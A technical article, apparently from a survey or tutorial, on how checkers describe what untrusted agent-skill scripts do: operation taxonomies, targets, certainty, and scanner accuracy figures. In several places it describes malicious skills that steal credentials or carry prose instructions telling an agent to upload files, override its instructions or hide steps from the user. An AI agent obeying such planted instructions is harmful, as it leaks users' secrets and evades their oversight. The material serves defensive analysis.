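# Describing what untrusted code does: operation types, targets and data direction for agent safety checks

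## What a safety check needs to know about a script

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, run shell commands and fetch web pages for a user. People extend agents with *agent skills*, which are folders of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms or backing up notes. Anyone can publish a skill, and public registries offer many of them. A script in a downloaded skill is usually *untrusted code*, meaning that the person running it has no reason to trust its author.

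Before anyone runs such a script, a checking program can list what the script would do to things outside itself: the files it would open, the hosts it would contact, the programs it would start and the environment variables it would read (named values that a program receives when it starts, often including access keys). Each of these actions is an *operation*. The list matters because a script in a skill usually has broad access.

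### What a skill contains and what it can reach

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a single file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short block of settings (the "frontmatter") giving the skill's name and description. Free-form instructions to the agent follow. Authors may add separate folders for scripts, reference documents, and templates and data, along with any other files. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) divides all this into metadata, code and instructions by content rather than location, so a line in the settings block that tells the agent always to use the skill counts as an instruction.

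Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the skill then works inside the agent's existing session, with the shell, files, network and credentials the agent already has. Installation lets a stranger's text and code use these existing privileges without creating new ones. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) calls this *ambient authority*, a term from the security literature, meaning that the skill inherits everything the host process may do, without anyone approving each credential. A backup script can therefore open the user's cloud keys as easily as the user's notes, unless something outside the script prevents it.

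The `allowed-tools` field in a skill's frontmatter lists tools that the agent can use without asking for approval. Every other tool remains available, so the list doesn't restrict what the skill can use. Few skill authors fill it in. Pandey and colleagues could parse the frontmatter of 6,061 marketplace listings, and only 770 of those declared anything in this field.

A user also can't count on the agent to notice trouble in the script, because the agent can run it without reading it. Agents load a skill in stages, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that an agent with file and code tools need not read a whole skill into its context.

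### Who does the checking

A registry can check a skill when its author publishes it. OpenClaw, the agent project behind the registry ClawHub, sends each published skill to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, where a language model summarises what the code does. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on those rated suspicious and blocks downloads of those rated malicious. OpenClaw tells users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. Other registries do less, and *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the scanners that registries run and found none at SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files.

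The person or program installing the skill can also check it. Help Net Security's *SkillSpector* describes NVIDIA's free scanner of the same name, which takes a folder, zip file or Git address and returns a list of findings, a risk score and a recommendation on whether to install the skill.

The remaining check is the agent's own permission gate, which acts when the script is about to run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write rules that allow a tool, forbid it or make the agent ask first. Shell rules match the text of the command the model writes. Anthropic's documentation warns that file rules do not cover a Python script that opens files itself. If a user has forbidden the agent to read a password file and the agent proposes to run `python3 scripts/backup.py`, the prompt shows only that line. Approving it allows everything the script does, including any access to the password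 file, unless an operating-system sandbox blocks that access. If the gate had a description of the script's operations, it could show the user what they would be approving.

### A seven-line example

The script below, notes-backup, is harmless. It belongs to an imaginary skill that backs up the settings of a note-taking program and then updates the user's notes folder.

```python
import os, subprocess, requests
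from pathlib import Path
settings = Path.home() / ".config" / "notes" / "settings.json"
token = os.environ["NOTES_TOKEN"]
text = settings.read_text()
requests.post("https://api.notes.example/v1/backup", data=text, headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {token}"})
subprocess.run(["git", "pull"])
```

Lines 1 and 2 load libraries, and line 3 only puts together the path `~/.config/notes/settings.json` without touching the file. The four remaining lines each perform one visible operation:

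- Line 4 reads the environment variable `NOTES_TOKEN`.
- Line 5 reads the settings file.
- Line 6 sends the file's text to `api.notes.example`, with the token in a header to identify the user.
- Line 7 runs the version-control program git, which fetches the latest copy of the notes.

*Static analysis*, which Møller and Schwartzbach define in *Static Program Analysis* as reasoning about a program's behaviour without running it, is the way to derive that list from the code. A person who reads line 7 and concludes that the script starts git has done a small amount of static analysis.

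Software usually begins by parsing the code into a *syntax tree*, a structure with a node for each call, assignment and expression. Line 7 becomes a call node for `subprocess.run`, with a list beneath it holding the strings "git" and "pull". A text search for "git pull" would find nothing, because the phrase never occurs in the script. A search for the full path on line 3 would also fail, because the code assembles the path from pieces.

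The analysis cannot always be exact. Møller and Schwartzbach recall the classical results of Turing and Rice that no procedure can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs, so automated reasoning has to approximate. A cautious tool gives an *over-approximation*, a result that includes everything the code can do and possibly more than it does in a given run. For example, it lists the `git pull` on line 7 even though an error on line 6 stops the script first if the backup host is unreachable. An analysis is *sound* if it guarantees an over-approximation, which Møller describes as safely approximating the program's actual behaviour. Scanners for skills tend to offer much weaker guarantees. Wu and colleagues assume soundness only for the patterns their analysers look for, so the analysers miss operations outside those patterns.

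A bare list also leaves out how the operations connect. A *source* is a point where sensitive or untrusted data enters a program, as the token does on line 4. A *sink* is a point where data can do harm or leave, as on line 6. *Taint analysis* marks the data at the source and follows the mark through the program to see whether it reaches a sink. Semgrep, a maker of code-scanning software, explains in its guide to the technique that assignments and function calls carry the mark along. In notes-backup, the mark passes from `NOTES_TOKEN` into the variable `token`, then into the header, and out to `api.notes.example`.

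### Almost the same list from a thief

Now take a script that steals credentials. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 hidden malicious skills and found a common build, a benign cover story with a covert payload. The credential thieves among them search the disk for key files and cloud configuration and send what they find to an address that the attacker controls. Set beside notes-backup, a small specimen might look like this:

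| Operation | notes-backup | Credential thief |
|---|---|---|
| Read an environment variable | `NOTES_TOKEN` | a cloud access key |
| Read a file | the notes program's settings | the user's cloud credentials |
| Send data to a host | `api.notes.example` | a host the attacker controls |
| Run a program | `git pull` | `git pull`, to look busy |

The types of operation and the flow from secret to network are identical, and only the targets differ. That is a good reason to record targets, but they are not enough to show whether a script is honest either. An honest tool for managing cloud servers has to read the cloud credentials, and a host name does not show who runs the host. If a thief had registered `api.notes.example` and written the same notes-backup script to collect other people's tokens, its list of operations and targets would be identical to the honest version's. The two would differ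 in who receives the data and what the user agreed to, neither of which is in the script.

Scanners often make this mistake. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind wrongly blocked skills and traced 36 per cent of them to access to credentials or local state, the largest single cause. Nearly half of that group concerned normal interactions with a service. For example, a detector blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user, for sending its API key to the service that had issued it. Notes-backup does much the same on line 6. SkillSpector would probably flag it too, since according to Help Net Security it flags calls to `subprocess` and traces environment variables and file contents to the network. Two high-severity findings are enough for SkillSpector to recommend against installing a skill that ships a Python script. Depending on the severity it assigns, it could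 therefore recommend against notes-backup even though the author did nothing wrong.

The list of operations is *evidence*. Anyone can check each entry against the line of code it describes, and the entry is right or wrong whatever the script is for. The decision to allow the script, block it or ask the user is a *verdict*, which also depends on the skill's purpose, its author's standing and how much risk the person deciding will accept. A bank's security reviewer and a hobbyist could both identify all four operations of notes-backup correctly and still decide differently. Wu and colleagues build their system on this separation and describe its output as a measurement, which other programs may then use to classify skills or detect malice. Pandey and colleagues likewise score what a bundle can do separately from whether it is malicious. In their sample of 6,309 listings, half showed evidence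 that they could run shell commands and about one in twenty received a threat verdict. A language model did most of the reading, so these shares are estimates, but the gap is far too wide to treat the ability to run commands as a sign of malice.

Even with more evidence than a static list provides, reviewers can disagree about whether a script is malicious because they define the word differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, note that access to environment variables may be ordinary configuration or covert theft, and that static analysis alone cannot reliably distinguish them. So they ran the 4,287 skills that static analysis had flagged in isolated containers baited with fake credentials, had two researchers review each skill that misbehaved, and confirmed 157 as malicious. Yang and colleagues later reviewed the same 157 skills, presumably unchanged,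 by hand using their own criteria, which separate intent from harm. They upheld 95 as malicious, reclassified 34 as benign and put the rest in between.

Verdicts, unlike operation lists, can be scored against a set of labelled skills, and three measures recur. *Recall* is the share of malicious items that a detector catches. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are right. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. Yang and colleagues gave skill-scanner, a detector from Cisco, 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, with the language model Qwen3.6 to help it. It blocked 843 of the malicious skills and 105 of the harmless ones:

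- recall: 843 of 886, or 95.1 per cent
- precision: 843 of 948 alarms, or 88.9 per cent
- false-positive rate: 105 of 591, or 17.8 per cent

None of these figures is much use alone. In the same trial, ClawHub's in-house rule engine had perfect precision because it blocked no harmless skills, but it caught only 7.4 per cent of the malicious ones. Precision also depends on the share of scanned skills that are malicious, and in this test set they were the majority.

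### Why one list of types for every language

The code for sending data to a host differs by language. Line 6 uses Python's `requests.post`, while JavaScript would use `fetch` and a shell script would run `curl`. A skill can also get data sent without containing any code. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last written step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation.

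If a checker kept separate rules for each of these forms, somebody would have to write "ask before data leaves the machine" four times and keep the four versions consistent, and any form that nobody thought of would be unguarded. Prose is the form that rules most easily miss. On a benchmark that expresses its attacks mainly in natural language, Yang and colleagues found that the rule-based modes of skill-scanner and SkillSpector caught 7.5 and 11.8 per cent of the malicious skills. A *taxonomy*, a fixed list of operation types onto which every language and file format is mapped, lets the same policy apply to the upload whether it is written in Python or in English. An analyser must still recognise the upload first, and a taxonomy does not by itself make prose easier to interpret.

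A fixed list of operation types also makes it easier to compare two versions of a skill, or two scanners' reports on the same skill. Pandey and colleagues let a language model title its own findings and got 4,246 findings under 2,458 different titles, most of which differed only in wording. They had to sort the titles into named patterns by keyword before they could count how often each pattern occurred. With a fixed list, the analyser does that sorting when it records each operation.

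The same vocabulary can describe what a skill claims to do. Wu and colleagues map both the description and the implementation onto 29 capabilities, then compare them by subtracting one set from the other. Suppose notes-backup is described as reading the settings file and sending it to the backup service. The declared set is {file read, network send}, while the set found in the code is {environment read, file read, network send, program run}. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the environment read and the program run, so a reviewer knows which two lines to ask about. Both are innocent in this case, because the service needs a token and the author forgot to mention git.

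## Choosing the list of operation types

A checker can subtract one set of capabilities from another only if both come from the same list, which someone has to write before the analysis starts. Four checkers for agent skills that appeared in 2026 use different lists. *PyCache Trap* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives its checker, execution-aware validation, seven types. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses six main categories for the detector of the same name. Wu and colleagues sort the 29 capabilities of Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV) into seven families. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) names eight resources for the tool SkillFortify and gives each one a level of access.

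| List | Types | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Execution-aware validation (Liao and colleagues) | read, write, net, exec, env, persist, agent | a separate label for the purpose |
| MalSkills (Wang and colleagues) | exec, net, file, env, install, crypto | finer subtypes under each category |
| BIV (Wu and colleagues) | 29 capabilities in seven families | a severity tier for each capability |
| SkillFortify (Bhardwaj) | filesystem, network, environment, shell, skill_invoke, clipboard, browser, database | a level for each resource: NONE, READ, WRITE or ADMIN |

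All four lists cover files, network connections, running programs and environment variables, which is enough to describe every line of notes-backup. They differ on almost everything else. The `persist` type covers persistence, the security term for changes that outlast the script, such as a scheduled job that runs it again the next day. The `agent` type covers text meant to take control of the agent. MalSkills has no main category for either, and execution-aware validation has no type for `install` or `crypto`.

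BIV's list needs its own table. BIV sets each capability's severity tier by weighing the capability's value to an attacker against how often harmless skills use it.

| Family | Capabilities | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Network | outbound HTTP, outbound socket, inbound, download-execute | High |
| Filesystem | read-project, read-sensitive, read-home, write, write-sensitive, enumerate, delete | Medium |
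| Process execution | process-exec, process-exec-shell, code-eval, code-eval-dynamic | High |
| Environment | env-access-specific, env-access-bulk, env-access-sensitive | High |
| Encoding | base64, crypto, compression | Medium |
| Credential | credential-read, credential-create, credential-transmit | Critical |
| Instruction-level | instruction-override, concealment, identity-hijack, silent-execution, exfiltration-instruction | Critical |

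Wu and colleagues divided the file and instruction families more finely than the other families because distinctions such as reading versus writing later helped them look for the causes of mismatches. All operations in a family have the same tier, so listing a folder and deleting one are both Medium.

### How SkillFortify's levels work

Bhardwaj orders the four levels from lowest to highest: NONE, READ, WRITE, ADMIN. READ lets a skill observe a resource, WRITE also lets it change the resource, and ADMIN also lets it grant or revoke access for others. A capability pairs a resource with a level, and it covers any capability that has the same resource and an equal or lower level. For example, (filesystem, WRITE) covers (filesystem, READ), but no network capability covers a filesystem capability. If several lines of a script use the same resource, the analyser keeps the highest level, so it describes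 a whole skill with eight levels, one per resource.

Simple rules assign the levels. A web address anywhere in the skill means at least network READ, and an HTTP method that submits or changes data, such as POST, means network WRITE. A reference to an environment variable means environment READ, and any shell command means shell WRITE. Notes-backup would therefore get these levels, if the tool treats the call to git as a shell command:

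- environment: READ
- filesystem: READ
- network: WRITE
- shell: WRITE

The other four resources stay at NONE. If the author had declared only filesystem READ and network WRITE, the check would report the environment and the shell as undeclared, the same two that BIV's subtraction finds.

The two methods give different answers when the declared and actual levels differ. Suppose the author declares filesystem WRITE because `git pull` updates the notes folder. BIV compares sets of names, so an undeclared read is still a violation. In SkillFortify, the declared write also covers reads, which is more lenient toward authors who mention only the more serious kind of access. However, a skill declared to save reports may then also read the user's cloud credentials without any violation, because the declared pair (filesystem, WRITE) contains no path.

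The shell level leaves out even more detail. Commands that list a folder and commands that erase one both count as shell WRITE. When notes-backup runs git, git contacts a server and changes files, but the script itself still has only filesystem READ. A declaration that matched the four inferred levels would pass the check even though git changes files. Bhardwaj proves that a skill with no reported violations cannot exceed its declared levels, but adds that the proof covers only the behaviours in the model and that the catalogue of these is necessarily partial. None of the published rules currently assigns ADMIN, the highest level.

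### Older lists

Malware analysts wrote some lists like these before agents existed, to describe hostile programs. The Malware Behavior Catalog separates the objectives of malware from low-level "micro-behaviors" that harmless programs also show, such as creating a file or a process. The security company Mandiant publishes capa, a free tool that looks for such behaviours in compiled programs. Each of its rules describes one capability, such as encoding data as base64, and many refer to an entry in the catalogue.

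Other lists describe ordinary software. Capslock, Google's tool for Go packages, follows calls from a package down to the standard library and reports categories of operation such as file access, network access and running other programs. Another category, CAPABILITY_UNANALYZED, marks code that the tool could not analyse, so readers can see where the analysis stopped.

Deno, a program for running JavaScript, enforces its list while the code runs. A script starts without access to the user's files, the network, environment variables or other programs. The user grants access with flags such as `--allow-read` and `--allow-net`, which can be limited to particular paths or hosts. According to Deno's documentation, a program started under `--allow-run` escapes these limits. SkillFortify's shell level has the same weakness.

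In *What's in a Package?*, Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues (2024) give the most careful account of how to build such a list. They collected 227 Java calls that can reach sensitive resources, first from the language's documentation, then from the fixes for 255 known vulnerabilities and from examples of common weaknesses. Two of them sorted the calls independently and negotiated their differences, ending with 15 capabilities under three resources: filesystem, network and process.

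Encoding and encryption fitted none of the three resources. The sorters agreed that these calls certainly did not belong under filesystem or network, so they put them under process. Reading an environment variable went under filesystem, and writing a log message counted as file output. Because there were only three headings and none for leftovers, the totals under each heading include operations that few readers would expect there.

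Rahman and colleagues also gathered 14 earlier lists of sensitive Java calls, which together contained 3,866 different calls. Only 16 of these appeared in more than three papers, but the lists disagreed less than this suggests, because one list supplied 3,585 calls and the median list had 13. After dropping abstract methods and calls outside their three resources, the researchers had 11 calls left to test against, and their own procedure had found nine of them. They added one of the missing two. The other, which reserves a network port, was considered sensitive by five earlier papers, but they left it out because a program that wants to receive data must also accept a connection, and that call was already on the list. They therefore had to decide which step counted as the operation.

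### How finely to divide

Execution-aware validation assigns the same type to reading a project file and reading an SSH key (a secret file that lets its owner log in to other machines), and SkillFortify assigns them the same capability. BIV assigns them different types because the sets it compares contain types but no targets, so only the type's name can show whether a file is sensitive.

This arrangement makes the type depend on the path, which may be unknown during analysis. If a script builds a path from a run-time value, an analyser with one `read` type can still record a file read with an unresolved target. With BIV's list, the analyser must choose between read-project, read-home and read-sensitive without knowing the path.

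Even a known path can fit more than one operation type. Notes-backup reads `~/.config/notes/settings.json`, which is in the user's home folder and might contain a password, so read-home and read-sensitive both fit. Exact comparison reports a mismatch whenever the same operation gets different labels. If the extractor for the description returned read-project and the extractor for the code returned read-home, the subtraction would report two mismatches for one harmless read, an undeclared read-home and an unused read-project.

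The choice of operation type can also change the severity. Reading an SSH key fits both read-sensitive, rated Medium, and credential-read, rated Critical. BIV's detector can override a language model's "safe" verdict when the risk reaches High, so the type chosen for one line of code may help decide whether the whole skill counts as malicious.

A separate field for sensitivity avoids most of this. In one of their prompts, Liao and colleagues ask their language model for the kind of action, its target and a true-or-false mark for sensitivity. If a security team later decides that a folder is sensitive, it can change the marks without changing the types. Deno's flags similarly combine a broad type with an optional list of targets.

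That suggests splitting a type when people would decide differently about two operations and the target cannot express the difference. By this rule, writing and deleting should be separate types. A user who lets a skill save reports in a folder has probably not agreed to let it empty that folder, and the path is the same in both cases. BIV has a delete type, whereas execution-aware validation would presumably record a deletion as a write. Access to SSH keys and access to project files do not need separate types, provided that the record includes a usable target.

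Storing fine detail still has an advantage, because a program can merge detailed records into broad totals but cannot recover detail that nobody stored. Rahman and colleagues count each package at four levels: the three resources, capabilities, individual calls, and every place where a call occurs. The Java package guice writes log messages in 35 places, which count as 35 at the finest level but as one call and one capability at the levels above. Merging only works if the detailed types nest inside the broad ones. MalSkills counts access to credential files under `env`, together with environment variables, while BIV has a separate credential family, so merging cannot make their environment totals comparable.

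### Acts, purposes and combinations

Anyone can verify a "network send" in the code, but calling it "exfiltration", the theft of data by sending it out, adds a claim about purpose. Liao and colleagues separate the two in their prompts. The *kind* is an act, such as file read or network access, and the *category* is a purpose or result, such as data upload or data exfiltration. Line 6 of notes-backup would have the kind "network" and the category "data upload". In a thief's copy, only the category of that line would change, so the disputable part of the description is in one field. Persistence appears in both lists, perhaps because it is hard to describe a persistent change without saying that it is meant to last.

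BIV's instruction-level family includes types such as identity-hijack and exfiltration-instruction, which imply malicious intent as well as describing behaviour. Wu and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the mismatches in this family are adversarial, far more than in any other family. But the first rule of their intent classifier assigns any instruction-level capability to "instruction hijacking", which is one of the adversarial intents, so much of the 96 per cent follows from the rule itself. The percentage would be more informative about skills if the types described only what the text tells the agent to do, and a later step assessed the motive.

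Purpose types also remove part of the benefit of a common list. When Python code uploads a file, BIV can record a file read and outbound HTTP, and the worse of these is rated High. When an English sentence tells the agent to upload the same file, BIV can also record exfiltration-instruction, which is rated Critical. A policy that relies on these tiers could therefore treat the same upload differently depending on whether it was written in Python or English.

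Types that combine several actions raise a different problem, double counting. If a script reads a secret, encodes it and sends it out, a type called "exfiltration chain" would add a fourth entry for three actions. Wu and colleagues avoid this for four combinations by making them separate flags outside the list of 29 types, but two others remain in the list. Download-execute combines a network operation with running a program, and credential-transmit combines a secret with a network send. Line 6 of notes-backup fits both outbound HTTP and credential-transmit because it transmits a token. The second label is accurate, but it puts a routine login to the user's own backup service in the Critical tier. A list of single actions, with combinations worked out afterwards from the data flow, would describe line 6 only once.

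### Six borderline cases

The next table classifies six cases under BIV and MalSkills. The MalSkills entries for the first four cases follow Wang and colleagues' published example calls. The other entries are the closest fit by name.

| Case | BIV | MalSkills |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a private SSH key | credential-read or read-sensitive | env |
| Installing a Python package with `pip` | process-exec or process-exec-shell | install |
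| Downloading a script and passing it straight to a shell | download-execute, in the network family | install |
| Encoding text as base64 | base64, in the encoding family | crypto |
| Editing the agent's permission rules | write-sensitive | file |
| Telling the agent in prose to hide a step from the user | concealment | no main category |

Only the edit to the permission rules falls in the same family under both lists. Even a single system can classify the same kind of command differently. MalSkills' table of rules puts the download-and-run command under `install`, but in another example, Wang and colleagues wrap the same kind of command in a call to a third-party library, and their extractor records a shell execution and an outbound connection.

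BIV's entry is right that *installing a package* is a way of running a program, but it is an unusual one because it brings in more code, by another author, that the checker has not read. A policy could recognise this from the target, but only if somebody maintained a list of package managers and their commands for every language. With a separate `install` type, the taxonomy's maintainer does this once for everybody. The download-and-run command also brings in unread code, so it belongs there too, and MalSkills' grouping seems the more useful of the two.

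*Base64 encoding* rewrites data as plain letters, digits and a few symbols. It changes nothing outside the program, so it is not an operation in the sense used here. Both lists include it because malware often encodes what it hides or sends, but ordinary web pages also use it to embed small images. Execution-aware validation has no type for it and instead decodes reversible encodings to look for commands underneath. BIV also records encoding as a step between a source and a sink, which is the better place for it because a reviewer wants to know that a secret was encoded on its way out and has little use for a count of encoders.

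*Changing the agent's own settings* is mechanically a file write, and both lists treat it as one. Its consequences are much wider, since an edited permission rule can let the agent run the next script without asking first. Bhardwaj's definitions class granting access to others as ADMIN, but the published rules would treat the edit as a file operation and assign filesystem WRITE. In execution-aware validation, a script that quietly edits a settings file would more likely count as `write` or `persist` than as `agent`, because Liao and colleagues' prompt defines `agent` through attacks made in text, such as overriding instructions or hijacking the agent's role.

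A type for changes to the agent's settings, memory or standing instructions would help because these changes can be made through prose as well as file edits. A file rule that matches paths would miss a sentence telling the agent to allow a certain tool from now on. A single type would put the sentence and the file edit under one policy. Many users want a skill to remember their preferences, so the type should cover harmless changes too, and the decision about a particular change can be made later.

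### What falls outside the list

Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that BIV's list can capture every relevant operation of a skill. They acknowledge that if this is wrong, the counts will omit any operation outside the list. BIV found 250,706 mismatches in 49,943 skills, and each necessarily concerns one of the 29 capabilities on its list.

A rough test of the assumption is to look for the other systems' types in BIV's list. The list has no entry for four of SkillFortify's eight resources (clipboard, browser, database and calls to other skills), or for `persist` or `install`. A script that reads the clipboard by starting a system utility would still be counted under process execution, which is the wrong total, while one that uses a library might not be counted at all.

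BIV's later stages show the same gaps. Wu and colleagues classify the intent behind each mismatch using a separate list of 36 entries, which includes persistence, clipboard monitoring and corrupting an agent's memory. None of these three has its own capability among the 29, so the classifier has to infer them from other evidence.

That second list was also incomplete. The full run produced three labels that the list's designers had not planned, for hidden affiliate income, hidden third-party billing and deceptive promotion. They covered only 27 of 163,754 classified mismatches, but this is weak evidence that little is missing, because the classifier receives only what the 29 capabilities have already caught. Two of the three labels concern money, and none of the four lists compared here has a type for spending money.

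In the human check of BIV, roughly one in ten definite judgements depended on how the list of capabilities was worded. Two people independently judged whether the evidence supported the claimed capability in each of 150 mismatches. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and they disagreed on twelve of those. In all twelve, they agreed on what the skill did but disagreed about which capability it fell under. Better code analysis would not have settled these disagreements, but clearer definitions might have, such as a written rule on when reading a secret file counts as reading a credential.

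The same study cannot test whether the list is complete, because its 150 cases came from BIV's output, which leaves out operations that have no type on the list. In a proper test, people would read a random sample of skills, write down every outside effect in their own words, and only then try to match each effect to a type on the list.

MalSkills has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues instruct their language model to return no record when no subtype fits, so an unfamiliar operation leaves nothing to review. Their detector missed eight of 100 malicious skills in its main test. They attribute the misses mainly to malice that their categories do not capture, such as documentation that persuades users to do something or sends them to an outside download. The system turns the language model's repeated discoveries into new rules, but each rule uses an existing operation type, so this improves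 coverage of the listed types without adding new ones.

An `other` type would be an easy improvement. It would hold operations that the analyser recognises as touching something outside the program but cannot name, along with the line of code responsible. It should stay separate from a category like Capslock's, which marks code that the tool could not analyse. If many clipboard reads appeared under `other`, the maintainers would know to add a clipboard type, but adding types would not reduce the amount of unanalysed code, which would require a better analyser.

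## Recording the target and direction of each operation

Once it has a list of types, an analyser can record each operation it finds. Liao and colleagues call an operation an effect and write it as *e* = (*k*, *t*, *ℓ*, *p*), where *k* is the kind (one of their seven types), *t* the target, *ℓ* the location in the source and *p* the provenance, meaning how the validator found the effect. For example, the read on line 5 of notes-backup would have the kind `read`, the path of the settings file as its target, line 5 of `scripts/backup.py` as its location and the syntax tree as its provenance.

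Someone deciding whether to run the script would want to know more than that, such as which way the data moves and whether the operation happens every time. A fuller record has eight fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | one entry from the taxonomy |
| Target | the path, host, program or variable |
| Direction | `in`, `out`, `both`, `none` or `unresolved` |
| Sensitivity | whether the target holds secrets or private data |
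| Location | the file, the line and the exact text |
| Provenance | the method that found the operation, such as a syntax tree or a language model |
| Certainty | `definite` or `possible` |
| Condition | any test in the code that decides whether the operation runs |

### Location, certainty and condition

The location should include the exact text as well as the line number, because a language model can report an operation that isn't there. Liao and colleagues accept a model's proposal only if the line exists, the quotation matches it character for character, the line performs an operation, and the variable or function named in the proposal connects the steps. Their validator keeps proposals that pass only some of these tests as advice to the reviewer and discards those with no support. In BIV, Wu and colleagues match quotations more loosely, ignoring capitalisation and extra spaces. This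 check rejects 5.7 per cent of the capabilities their model claims, including some real ones that the model misquoted.

BIV gives no location for 13.9 per cent of its capability mismatches, because it infers the capability from a combination of other evidence. The records mark these cases, so a reviewer knows there is no line to look up.

The record should have a separate field for certainty because a reliable method can still give an uncertain result. A parser can establish that `client.post(note)` is a call, but `client` might be a web client or an object that adds notes to a list in memory. The record should list this call as a "possible" network send and line 6 of notes-backup as a "definite" one, because line 6 calls the `requests` library directly.

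How far to trust a record also depends on whether it came from code or instructions. When Wu and colleagues had a panel of language models review findings from 69 skills, the panel upheld 74.8 per cent of the capabilities extracted from code and 64.6 per cent of those extracted from instructions. The two judges that took no part in the extraction agreed with each other on only 68.9 per cent of decisions, so these results are only a rough guide, but they suggest that findings from instructions need more checking.

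To record the condition on an operation, Liao and colleagues' prompt about actions implied by prose includes a true-or-false field called `guarded`. This field cannot distinguish an upload that waits for the user's confirmation from one that runs only after a certain date. Copying the condition itself into the record, for example `if args.upload`, preserves the difference. The analyser should record the operation even when the condition appears to make it safe. In execution-aware validation, a skill's own claim that it asks for confirmation does not stop the data-flow checks.

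### One spelling for each target

Several different paths can refer to the same file. For example, `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` and, from Ana's notes folder, `../.ssh/id_rsa` can all lead to the same key, but a rule that compares text would match only one of these paths. The analyser therefore has to *normalise* each target, which means rewriting it in one agreed form. It should also keep the original path, because normalising sometimes goes wrong.

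Home directories differ between users, and a registry checks a skill before it has any users, so the record needs a symbol such as `<home>`. The symbol is the same for everyone, and a checker on Ana's machine can replace it with `/home/ana`. The analyser also has to distinguish a tilde that means the home directory from a literal one. A shell expands the tilde in `~/notes.txt` to the home directory, but Python's `open("~/notes.txt")` looks for a folder named `~`. Relative paths need a similar symbol, `<cwd>`, for the current working directory, which is the folder the script runs in.

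The same path can lead to different places on different machines. In `/data/current/../keys`, the two dots mean "the folder above", so the path leads to `/data/keys` if `current` is an ordinary folder. If `current` is a *symbolic link*, an entry on the disk that points somewhere else, and it points to `/srv/releases/7`, the path leads to `/srv/releases/keys`. An analyser can follow links inside the skill's own folder but not links on a machine it cannot inspect, so the record has to leave that part unresolved. A program that enforces a file rule must then work out the real path when the script opens the file. Something could still change the target in the short time between the check and the opening. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), which proposes ways to prove that a skill stays within its declared capabilities, excludes such changes from the proof and relies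 on an audit log to reveal them afterwards.

Wildcards should be recorded as written, because the files that match `*.json` can change from one day to the next and a list made during analysis may soon be out of date. The caller matters here too, since a shell replaces the asterisk with matching names, while `subprocess.run(["ls", "*.json"])` passes it to `ls` unchanged.

For network addresses, Liao and colleagues require an exact match on three parts: the scheme (such as `https`), the host in its standard spelling, and the port the connection will use. `https://API.notes.example/v1/backup` and `https://api.notes.example:443/v1/backup` therefore have the same target, because host names are not case-sensitive and 443 is the default port for `https`. A subdomain such as `files.api.notes.example` counts as a different host. They don't compare the rest of the address, but the record should keep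 it, because on a site where many people publish code under one host name, the path may be the only sign of whose code a script downloads.

Reading the script can't show whether a redirect will send the data to another host. The server at `api.notes.example` can answer the request on line 6 with a redirect to another address, which `requests` will normally follow. If the redirect has status code 307 or 308, the library sends the same body again, so the settings text would reach the second host, although the library removes the token if the host has changed. Liao and colleagues therefore rely on a control on outgoing traffic where the skill runs to handle redirects and changes in which machine a host name points to.

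A program target has at least three parts: the name in the code, the file that the system finds under that name, and the arguments. The name `git` can lead to different files on different machines because the system searches a list of folders for it. A registry therefore can't resolve the name to a file, but a checker on the user's machine can. The arguments should stay in a list because joining them with spaces would make one argument containing a space look like two. The target should also include the working directory, since many commands, such as `git pull`, act on the folder they start in.

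For environment variables, the main distinction is between one named variable and all of them. `os.environ["NOTES_TOKEN"]` has the target `NOTES_TOKEN`, whereas `dict(os.environ)` copies every variable, including keys for services unrelated to the skill. BIV uses separate types for the two cases and raises a skill's risk to Critical when the code sends the whole environment over the network. With a target field, one type covers both cases, and `dict(os.environ)` gets the target `*`.

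### Partly known, unresolved and none

Code often reveals only part of a target. If a script builds an address from a region name and `.notes.example`, the analyser can record the host as `*.notes.example`. Metere treats each effect as a capability paired with a value, and the value can be a pattern that represents a set of possible paths for a file or hosts for a connection.

A pattern has to include everything the unknown part could contain. If a script opens `<home>/notes/` followed by a name that arrives at run time, the pattern `<home>/notes/*` is too narrow unless the code rejects names containing `../`, which would lead out of the folder. Without that check, the analyser can only report that the path is somewhere on the disk. A region name inserted into a host name has the same problem, since a slash in it would end the host name early and send the request elsewhere. In both cases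 the narrower pattern assumes normal use, which is a poor basis for judging code by an untrusted author.

When the analyser can't determine any useful part of a target, the record should say `unresolved`, which must be distinct from `none`. A script that never goes online and a script that contacts an address it reads from a file might both leave the network column of a report blank, and a reviewer would take the second to be as harmless as the first. Metere distinguishes the two cases with values from program analysis theory, where "bottom" means no effect and "top" means the effect could be anything. If a script runs code it builds from text, the whole script gets top. A program the script starts also gets top, unless the analyser has examined that program. Metere's published tool is simpler than the theory and uses pattern-based scanners, but it still assigns top to code that builds or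 loads other code at run time.

The four levels in Bhardwaj's SkillFortify start at NONE and include no value for "unknown". If a script reads a web address from a file at run time, the rule for web addresses has nothing to match. Unless another rule matches the call, the network level stays at NONE, the same as for a script that never uses the network.

A record with an unresolved target is still useful if the operation type is known. "Sends data to an unknown host" is a clear warning, and a user can refuse the operation. The record is less useful when the analyser cannot tell which operation will occur, and the type should then be `unresolved`. A later section, "Code that is computed or fetched at run time", covers why some values stay unknown.

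### Which way the data moves

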